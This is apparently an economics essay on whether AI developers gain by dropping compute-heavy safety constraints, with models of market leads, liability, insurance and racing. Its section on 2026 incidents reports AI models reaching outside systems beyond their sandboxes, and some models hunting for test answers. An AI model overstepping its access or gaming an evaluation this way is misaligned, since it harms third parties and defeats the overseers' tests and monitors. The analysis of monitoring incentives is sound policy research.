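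Other observers were less sure. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists becoming too deeply embedded to replace among the things Anthropic still needed to achieve. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". The change in market share between August and November is compatible with both views, because switching costs keep a developer's existing customers from leaving, but in a market growing this fast most of the spending is not yet committed to any developer.

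Customer data could also preserve a lead. A developer that sees how its model fails in daily use knows what to fix, and may train on those examples if its customers let it. But a developer that wants to keep more of this data may lose customers, as Anthropic's trouble over data retention suggests.

Capital probably matters more. A lead attracts investment, which the developer spends on compute, and the extra compute keeps the developer ahead after the original advantage has gone. If compute doubles every six months, a developer with 10% more than its rival stays about 0.8 months ahead for as long as it keeps the extra 10%. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments in November, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

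Pilz and colleagues explain why large spenders can stay ahead even as AI becomes cheaper. Better chips and algorithms let smaller developers match last year's best performance (the "access effect") and let the largest developers exceed it (the "performance effect"). But rivals can also raise money. Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

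A developer can also use its best model to speed up its own research. Anthropic's core business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Faster research doesn't by itself lengthen a developer's lead in time. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with research that goes faster the better their current model is, and one of them is 1.6 months ahead. It stays 1.6 months ahead, because the other reaches every stage, and every increase in speed, 1.6 months later. The gap between their models does widen, because if research doubles in speed, 1.6 months contain as much progress as 3.2 months did before. To lengthen its lead in time, the leader needs something that its rival does not get later, such as a larger share of the world's chips.

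### What shortens a lead

If rivals know that the first developer to drop a constraint has switched off its monitors, they can do the same without having to work out how anything works, as they would to copy an invention.

Research on business strategy gives more reasons to expect short leads. It calls the first company to sell in a new market the "first mover", but the text below uses "pioneer" to avoid confusion. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes advantages for both pioneers and followers. A pioneer may lead in technology, buy up scarce resources first and keep customers who find it costly to switch. Followers can use what the pioneer paid to learn, wait until they know what customers want and enter with newer technology. They may also benefit if the pioneer is slow to change.

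Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) lists four market conditions, at least one of which must hold for a pioneer's advantage to last. Two of them, switching costs and scarce resources that the pioneer can buy first, clearly exist in AI. Lieberman adds that buying up resources seldom gives a large advantage in practice, though chips may be scarcer than most. Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, seem weak in AI because one company's use of a model does little to make it more useful to others. The fourth condition is that the pioneer can keep its technology to itself, which Lieberman thinks is difficult where progress is rapid.

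The best-known test of whether pioneers keep their lead is *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993). Earlier studies had found that pioneers held around 30% of their markets, but they used databases of surviving firms, and in one of these, staff at 52% of the firms described their own firm as a pioneer. Golder and Tellis instead used publications from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 consumer product categories, and analysed 36 of the categories in detail. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed, 11% still led their markets, and the average pioneer's market share was 10%. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer had led for five years.

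Many companies known as pioneers actually followed others into the market. MITS sold personal computers before Apple did, and a light beer called Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years before Miller Lite. Pioneers of durable goods failed more than twice as often as pioneers of other products, which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change.

Later work mostly agrees. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers did worse where customers cared most about quality and where later entrants gained most from newer technology. Both conditions describe AI models well. European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived, according to a 2016 study described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The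 same article cites 2003 research that found pioneering reduced long-run profits on average. After almost four decades, Lieberman concluded that being first is better in some circumstances and that luck matters more than researchers like to admit.

One of Golder and Tellis's results favours the fourth premise. Among early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market first began to grow quickly, only 8% had failed, 53% still led, and the average share was 28%. A market that grows nearly fivefold in ten months may well be at that stage, in which case developers are competing for a position that could last for decades. But OpenAI seemed to hold that position in January and had lost it by the summer. Markets such as beer and cameras may also be poor guides to one in which companies replace their products every few months.

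Falling costs also shorten leads. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, it halves about every three months, and a leader can't charge a high price for long unless it keeps improving its models. In December 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the best closed models. Customers have little reason to pay more for a leader's model once a downloadable one meets their needs. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect that others will usually be able to reproduce a new capability soon after it appears, even if the leader never shares its model.

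### When the gain is large

A rough calculation shows how much a developer's gain from a lead depends on keeping its customers. Suppose a developer that was level with its rivals gets *L* months ahead, and each month of the lead adds *c* to its monthly revenue. By the time the rivals catch up, the developer has collected *c* × *L*² / 2 in extra revenue. If a fraction *s* of the new business then stays for another *T* months, the developer collects a further *s* × *c* × *L* × *T*.

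The change in market share between August and November gives a value for *c*. The shift was $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month, and took about three months, so *c* is about a third of a billion dollars. The table uses the delays from the earlier conversion of compute into months. It assumes that the constraint covered all of the developer's work and that its rivals keep their own constraints.

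| Constraint dropped | Lead | Extra revenue if all new customers leave when the lead ends | Extra revenue if half stay for another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% overhead | less than 3 days | $1 million | $170 million |
| 20% overhead | 1.6 months | $0.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Half of all compute | 6 months | $6 billion | $18 billion |

The figures are probably too high, because they are calculated as if better models caused the whole shift, and they leave out the cost of serving the new customers. Those in the first row should be zero, since hardly any company changes its supplier over a lead of less than three days. In the second row, the gain is about nine times as large if half of the new customers stay as it is if none do. If none stay, the gain grows with the square of the lead, so short leads are worth very little.

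The first developer to skip the constraint gains most when the constraint takes up a large share of its compute and its rivals are close enough that a few weeks could change who leads. It gains even more if it uses those weeks to develop an ability that no other model has. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader may then have little competition, or even a monopoly, until others catch up. A lead is also worth more if investors respond by funding more chips, or if research is speeding up.

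The gain from dropping a constraint is trivial when its overhead is about 1%, when cheaper models already do what customers want, or when rivals drop the same constraint within days. It is also small for a developer that is far behind. But any developer that drops a constraint with a 20% overhead frees chips for other work, and one that is renting compute at short notice has a reason to drop the constraint even if it never takes the lead.

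## Which risks fall on others

The developer's share of the added risk depends on whom a failure would hurt. Customers can leave or sue, so harm to them costs the developer a good deal. Strangers can sue but have no business to take away, and people not yet born can do neither.

| Who bears the harm | What brings the cost back to the developer | Where that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Repairs, delays, a lower share price | It may misjudge the odds |
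| Its customers | Lost sales, contracts, lawsuits | Buyers can't see rare risks in advance |
| Rival developers | Lawsuits over direct damage | They have no claim over stricter rules or shared blame |
| The public | Lawsuits, regulation, bad publicity | Harm may be thinly spread, late, hard to trace or larger than the developer's assets |
| Future people | The concern of people alive now | They can't buy, vote or sue |

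### Customers

Competition can make products safer when the buyers are the people at risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that sells an AI system to many households. Each household will pay at most what the system is worth to it, minus the harm it expects from using it. If the system is worth $100 to a household that expects $30 of harm, the developer can charge at most $70. The developer therefore bears the whole $30 and gains if it can remove the harm for less.

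The price reflects the harm only if buyers know about it and take it into account. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider households that overlook it because of behavioural biases.

Paying customers notice ordinary failures within days, such as a coding assistant that deletes files or a chatbot that quotes the wrong prices. They know which product is to blame and can switch to another. A developer that dropped a check for such failures would probably lose more in sales than it saved in compute, so the third premise is false for constraints of this kind. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about established industries. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they have not generally raced to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of failures.

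Customers have also started to sue AI developers. In December 2025 a California resident brought a class action against OpenAI and the analytics company Mixpanel over a data breach that affected thousands of users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* describes a May 2026 complaint by a user who alleges that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm. These are allegations, and a complaint costs a developer little unless the developer settles or loses. But customers, unlike strangers, can usually rely on a contract.

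The market does much less to discourage rare failures. Suppose a check prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen once in ten years. For most of that time, customers notice no difference between a developer that runs the check and one that doesn't, except that the unchecked product may be cheaper. Many constraints also apply during training or testing, before the model has any customers.

### Rivals

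An accident at one AI company may lead to stricter rules for every AI company. If five companies each had to spend $100 million on new procedures, the one that caused the accident would pay only a fifth of the $500 million total. Its rivals could sue it for damage to their own systems, but probably not for the cost of complying with a new law.

An accident can also help rivals, because some customers may switch to them. The developer then loses more than the industry as a whole does, which gives it an extra reason to be careful.

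### Outsiders and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during a test in which Hugging Face had no part. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had been looking for the answers to the test. The company had left off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the models had also entered accounts on four other services.

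Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations from test environments that should have had no internet access. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

The incidents matter here because monitoring uses compute. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer that uses compute for monitoring also has to be willing to stop work when the monitors detect a problem.

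OpenAI bore some of the cost itself. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation, which experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. Forlini's best guess was about $7 million, though OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget. At OpenAI's August run rate of $40 billion, $7 million is about an hour and a half of revenue.

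Delay was probably more expensive. OpenAI introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and one of its engineers said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. Anthropic also paused training, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect its share price when it went public.

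Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and examine more than 17,000 actions by the models. It asked OpenAI for $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Paying in full would have cost OpenAI less than a day's revenue.

Customers do not seem to have punished OpenAI much for the incident, since it gained ground on Anthropic between August and November. It might have gained more otherwise, and the new monitoring may have reassured some buyers. But a business choosing a model had little reason to care what had happened to Hugging Face, and Anthropic, the obvious alternative, had disclosed incidents of its own.

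The law may do more. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say lawsuits over such incidents would most likely depend on negligence. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. This should become easier as incidents become more common, so the developers responsible for the earliest incidents may pay the least in damages.

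Laws against hacking fit intrusions by autonomous AI less well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company is liable under it when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which may not cover a company that carelessly releases a system capable of such harm. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, according to ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Investigates OpenAI Over Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

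The largest known penalty that either company might face is a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales, which the European Commission can impose under the European Union's AI Act. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In October it asked both companies for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed from Euronews. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that in early December the Commission was assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January.

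At November's rate of sales, a 3% fine would be about $2.1 billion for OpenAI and $2.4 billion for Anthropic. Dropping a 20% overhead would bring in between $0.4 billion and $3.6 billion in extra revenue, according to the earlier rough calculation, so a developer certain of the maximum fine would often do better to keep the constraint. If it thought the chance of a fine was one in ten, the expected fine would be only about $0.2 billion.

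Internal testing may also be exempt from the EU AI Act, which does not apply to research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The article also includes the contrary view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption holds, a developer could stop monitoring its internal tests without risking a fine under the Act.

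### Harm that is thinly spread, late or hard to trace

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and soon learned who was responsible. But the two organisations that Anthropic reached would have had no one to sue if Anthropic had kept quiet. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem, in which the party that caused the harm never comes to court. A developer that expects to stay hidden has less reason to take care, however rich it is.

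Harm to the public is often harder to trace than a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that responsibility may be divided among the developer of a model, the company that builds an application on it, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. In May 2026 a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had enabled a shooting at Florida State University, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hit With Class Action Lawsuit*. In such a case, the shooter's own decisions come between the model and the victims.

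To blame a missing constraint, someone harmed by a model would also have to show that the constraint would probably have prevented the harm, and the developer has most of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that full information about how developers manage risk is not public.

When harm is spread thinly across many people, few of them have a reason to complain. Someone who loses $5 won't hire a lawyer, even if ten million others lose the same amount. A class action can combine such claims, but only if there is a company to sue and a measurable loss. Askell and colleagues give the example of AI systems reducing people's trust in what they read online. No single developer causes that, and a court could not easily determine how much each one owes.

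Delayed harms count for less in a company's calculations. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year counts a loss 20 years away at about 15% of its size. If victims could trace the harm to the company in only one case out of five, a $1 billion harm 20 years away would count as about $30 million.

A system may also harm someone other than its buyer. Courts buy software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but a biased estimate hurts the defendant. Askell and colleagues also describe facial recognition, which can violate the privacy of people who never chose to use it. Microsoft called for regulation that would require every company to invest in safeguards against such misuse. Even a company that wants safeguards might find that they cost more than it would gain from them.

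Future people have the weakest protection. A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn in later decades, but not the harm that others suffer in those decades because of the company, unless someone makes it pay for that harm. Staff, voters and regulators may act on behalf of future people, but they will not bear the consequences themselves.

### Damages larger than the company

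A court can't collect more than a company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability like one that causes $30,000. In the same way, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

In Shavell's model, a company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If an accident would cause harm *H*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

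*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*.

A company that is indifferent to risk, owns assets *A* worth less than *H* and must pay for any harm it causes will instead minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*.

It spends too little because it counts only *A*. If its assets are small enough, it spends nothing at all.

This result holds under strict liability, where a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The choice of rule can make a large difference. Suppose a developer worth $1.2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in November, could cause a disaster costing $12 trillion. Monitoring would cost the developer $400 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.05% to 0.04%. All of these numbers except the valuation are invented.

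| Whose loss | Expected yearly loss without monitoring | Expected yearly loss with monitoring | Value of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $6 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Developer under strict liability | $600 million | $480 million | $120 million |
| Developer under negligence | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |

Society would want the developer to keep the monitoring. Under strict liability, the developer would be better off dropping it, because it costs $400 million and saves the developer only $120 million. Under negligence, the developer would keep the monitoring, because taking the required care frees it from all liability. The table leaves out the losses that a disaster would cause the developer even without a lawsuit.

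The negligence rule works only if a court regards monitoring as part of the required care. There is little settled practice for AI, and if most developers had dropped their monitors, a court might hesitate to call one of them careless for doing the same.

Negligence law can make a developer careful, but it doesn't make the developer do less of a risky activity. In the example, a developer that keeps its monitors pays nothing towards the remaining $4.8 billion of expected harm, so it has little reason to train fewer or smaller models. This kind of liability therefore gives developers more reason to keep monitors than to slow training. Shavell found the same weakness in his model, where a company that takes proper care may still engage in an activity that does more harm than good.

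### Insurance

Insurers could shift some of the risk back to developers by charging higher premiums for careless work. But major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Guerreiro and colleagues, citing 2025 reporting, see this as a sign of how uncertain and disputed the risks are.

If these exclusions also leave a business that uses AI without cover for AI failures, the business may ask the developer to promise compensation in its contract. The promise would return some of the cost to the developer, but it would not help outsiders unless the business was liable to them.

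Developers may not want full insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 in assets would need $100,000 of insurance, and 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Someone who dislikes risk may still buy insurance if they have enough assets, but in the model, people with few assets and people indifferent to risk buy none.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. The earlier paper contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can check easily, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which is harder to judge. An insurer could probably verify that an AI developer's monitors were running, since they use chips that it can count. It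 would have more trouble judging whether staff would stop a test when an alarm came.

### When the developer would be ruined too

A catastrophe large enough to hurt the whole public would probably destroy the developer too. Its owners would lose their money, and in the worst case they and their staff would die. Self-interest might therefore seem enough to make the developer guard against such a catastrophe.

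A developer that shares in the harm it causes still counts only its own loss. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer that suffers as much from external harm as any single household does. Suppose there are a million households, and each extra sale earns the developer $100 but causes a tenth of a cent of harm to every household and to the developer. The developer makes the sale because $100 exceeds its own loss, even though the total harm is about $1,000.

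A large company has much more to lose than one household. A developer worth $1.2 trillion might gain $0.4 billion to $3.6 billion by dropping a constraint with a 20% overhead, ignoring the costs of serving the extra customers. It should then keep the constraint if it believes that dropping it would raise its chance of ruin by more than about 0.03 to 0.3 percentage points. If the constraint takes half of its compute, the gain is $6 billion to $18 billion and the threshold rises to 0.5 to 1.5 points. Self-interest may therefore be enough to prevent large and obvious risks.

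It does much less against small risks of enormous harm. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and each life is valued at only $1 million. A gain of $3.6 billion would then justify an added risk of about 1 in 2 million for society, but about 1 in 300 for the developer. If the benefit to customers made the total gain fifty times as large, the justified risk for society would rise only to about 1 in 44,000. The developer would still take risks between 1 in 44,000 and 1 in 300 that everyone else should refuse.

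The people who run a company care about more than its value. Askell and colleagues treat the pure profit-seeker as something like a worst case, because other motives generally favour more care. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is some evidence of restraint. It gave only a limited group access to the Claude Mythos model so that the company could learn about the risks before a wider release. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer limits a release in this way only if its own expected loss from an ordinary sale exceeds the price. Anthropic may have thought its expected loss was that large, or it may have cared about the harm to others.

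A developer acts on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose dropping a constraint is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of ruin. A developer that puts the added risk at 1 point will keep the constraint, and one that puts it at 0.1 points will drop it, even though both would lose the same amount in a disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. They show that making a developer pay for all the harm it causes would then not be enough, because an optimistic developer expects to pay less. A developer that thinks there is no risk at all always releases its system.

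The model assumes this optimism and doesn't show that real companies share it, but prominent people in AI do disagree about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismissed such fears as overblown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the risks are real and that the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn".

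When several developers each estimate the risk of dropping a constraint, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to drop it first, and the lowest of several estimates is more likely to be too low than the average is. That developer could still be right, in which case dropping the constraint would do little harm.

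## How shared risk and the contest for the lead combine

A developer comes out ahead by dropping a constraint when

*G* > *s* × *p* × *H*,

where *G* is the gain, *H* is the harm a disaster would cause, *p* is how much dropping the constraint adds to the chance of that disaster, and *s* is the share of the harm that the developer bears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping a constraint gains a developer $500 million, of which $400 million comes from rivals' customers. Dropping it also adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and the developer would bear 5% of that cost. Society's expected loss is then $2 billion, but the developer's is only $100 million, so the developer comes out $400 million ahead. If it bore more than 25% of the cost, its expected loss would exceed $500 million and it would keep the constraint.

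If the developer took no sales from rivals, it would gain only the $100 million of new business, and its choice would change at 5% instead of 25%.

| Share of the harm borne | Developer's expected loss | If it gains $500 million | If it gains only $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 million | Drops the constraint | Drops the constraint |
| 5% | $100 million | Drops the constraint | Breaks even |
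| 15% | $300 million | Drops the constraint | Keeps it |
| 25% | $500 million | Breaks even | Keeps it |
| 40% | $800 million | Keeps it | Keeps it |

A developer that bears between 5% and 25% of the harm therefore drops the constraint only because it can take business from others.

Suppose there are five such developers, and each would bear 5% of the harm. A company that owned all five would gain $100 million from dropping the constraint but expect to lose $500 million, so it would keep the constraint, though each of the five would drop it on its own. Even this company would ignore the three quarters of the harm that falls on others. It would also ignore the benefits to customers, which would have to exceed $1.9 billion for dropping the constraint to benefit society overall.

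### Three developers and one prize

The developer in this example takes its rivals' behaviour as fixed. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers that choose their speed at the same time. Each puts a fixed share of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

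Slower research gives the developers more time to learn about safety before their AI systems become very capable. In the main version of the model, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. But the developers also spend longer with systems that are already dangerous. If they learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them.

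Each developer's expected payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *w* × *P*).

*T* is the number of months the developer takes to finish, and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *B* is the value of the business the developer has whether or not it wins, *P* is the prize, and *w* is the developer's chance of winning. A catastrophe at any one developer reduces the payoffs of all three to zero.

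A developer's chance of winning depends on how early it finishes compared with the others. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^*k*, where *k* measures how much the contest rewards speed. Gan sets *k* at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer that finishes a year before both of its two rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish at the same time. A late developer can still win, because customers can switch to a later model.

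### The hurdle for one more month

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year comes to 12%, which means a catastrophe probability of about 11%. The "hurdle" is the reduction in total hazard that would make a developer accept one more month of delay. For racing developers it is

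*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*q*.

*N* is the number of developers, and *q* = *P* / (*P* + *NB*) is the prize's share of the total they could win or keep. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize share of one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month.

The formula comes from what a single developer gains by finishing a month earlier. The developer avoids a month of discounting, worth 0.25% of its payoff, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3% to about 35%, which adds another 2.5%. It will therefore slow down only if a month's delay reduces the hazard by at least 2.75%. Each developer causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay by one achieves a third of what the same delay by all three would. No developer will therefore slow down alone unless a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

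Under a common rule, all three slow down together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes and everyone benefits from the full reduction in hazard. The hurdle is then just the discount rate, 0.25% a month.

Gan divides the racing hurdle into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. Most of the contest's share also depends on the hazard externality. If developers competed for the prize but counted all the hazard they caused, the hurdle would be 2.75%, of which the contest would supply 2.5 points. The other 5 points appear only when each developer ignores the danger it creates for the other two. Because the contest and the externality multiply each other, their combined effect can't be divided neatly between them.

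### Removing one force at a time

The table shows the outcome with both forces, with each alone, and with neither. The 37 months in the second row comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the paper reports the other figures.

| Forces at work | Hurdle, per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
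| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Ending the contest first would lower the catastrophe probability by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. If developers already counted all the hazard they cause, ending the contest would contribute only 39% of that reduction. The average over the two orders is about 65%. Either change alone would more than halve the probability.

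The common rule in this comparison nearly halts capability research. The developers use only 0.06% of their compute for it and still finish in 69 months, because compute in the model doubles every six months whatever they do. It would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time, and investors might not pay for that much growth in an industry that had nearly stopped improving its AI systems. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the developers would use 7.7% of their compute for capability research and finish in 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

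These results depend heavily on *k*, the strength of the contest. If *k* were half as large, racing developers would take about 29 months and the catastrophe probability would fall to 49%. If it were twice as large, they would put every chip not reserved for safety into capability research and finish in under 15 months, and the catastrophe probability would be 81%. Real leads seem to last only months and customers can leave, which suggests a weaker contest, but investors' reactions and the lasting market shares of some early leaders suggest a stronger one.

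More compute for safety would help, but racing developers would undo part of the benefit. Gan considers a requirement that every developer put 25% of its compute into safety research instead of 5%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but developers raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute because each month of delay now reduces the hazard by less. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower the probability to about 4%. Developers would also speed up if safety research became more productive. A 25% productivity gain would lower the probability to 63% if they kept their speed, but only to 66% once they sped up.

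In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before from finishing early. The model includes no estimate of how well the audits would work.

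Both forces would also disappear in the model if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up all of them equally. A developer would then weigh the whole added hazard against its own gain from finishing earlier, and would choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which Gan's model omits.

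### When one developer slows down alone

Gan also has one developer restrict itself while the other two choose whatever speed suits them.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Catastrophe probability | Probability if all three kept the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one developer's restraint achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The two rivals slow down somewhat because, with one competitor nearly out of contention, a head start is worth a little less to them. Their hurdle falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

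When one of three developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each developer keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's prize is worth exactly three times that business, so a very small restriction on one developer does not change its rivals' speed.

The next table uses the payoff formula to estimate roughly what each developer would get in these situations, with the payoff from an ordinary race set at 100. In the last row, one developer abandons the common rule and returns to 50% research while the others keep to 0.06%.

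| Situation | Payoff of the developer that acts alone | Payoff of each other developer | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 100 | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others race | 80 | 210 | 57% |
| All three keep the common rule | – | 330 | 6% |
| One breaks the common rule | 470 | 110 | 39% |

The developer that slows down alone is less likely to lose everything, but its chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by a fifth. Its rivals receive most of the benefit of its caution, since they are more likely to survive and have one fewer competitor.

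The first mover here is the developer that breaks the common rule. Breaking it increases that developer's payoff by about 40% but raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% to 39%. All three developers do much better under the rule than in the race, but each would do better still by breaking it while the others comply. Gan therefore expects that a voluntary pledge to keep a common speed would fail.

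### How much the numbers can bear

The figures of 18 months and 75%, and the assumption of three companies, come from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also ran the model with a catastrophe probability of 25% at full speed. In that run, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe to about 4%. Removing the contest achieves 69% of the improvement if done first, but only 20% if done second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger force.

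Gan did not measure how strongly the market rewards a lead. Instead, Gan assumed that racing developers devote 50% of their compute to capability research and set *k* to the value that makes them choose that share. The 7.5 points are therefore the remainder that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain, and they would include the effect of any other reason developers have to hurry.

One such reason is optimism. If the catastrophe probability at full speed were below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality would push developers past 50% research even without a contest. A developer that believed the probability was that low would behave the same way, even if it were wrong. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, though for a broader question than the danger of a full-speed takeoff. Real developers might race mainly because they think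 the danger is small, in which case ending the contest would slow them much less than the model suggests.

The discount rate also affects the split. Gan uses 3% a year, which is low for a company. At 10% a year, about 0.8 percentage points of the same 8.3% hurdle would come from discounting, 1.7 from the hazard externality and 5.8 from the contest.

If the takeoff period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, no value of *k* would make developers settle on 50% research. If *k* stayed at 0.075, they would race at the maximum of 95%. A short takeoff weakens the case for delay because each month spent with a dangerous model then carries more of the total risk.

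The hazard externality in the model covers only the danger that one developer creates for the other developers' businesses. It is smaller than the externality in the ordinary sense, which includes harm to the public. If a catastrophe cost the public nine times as much as it cost the three developers together, each developer would count one thirtieth of the harm it caused instead of one third. Gan also leaves out the benefits that customers lose through delay. Unless those were larger than the public's losses from a catastrophe, counting both would call for an even slower pace than the common rule. Companies that cared about some of the public's losses would find pacing easier to sustain, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh.

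The model also leaves revenue from customers during the takeoff period out of the developers' payoffs. A monitor that uses chips meant for customers therefore wouldn't lower a developer's payoff, and the developer would have no reason to switch it off. The model is a good fit for slower training, which makes a developer finish later. It barely applies to OpenAI's 20% overhead, except where the monitors take compute from capability research.

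### Does another rival make the race worse?

Gan finds that adding developers makes each of them race harder.

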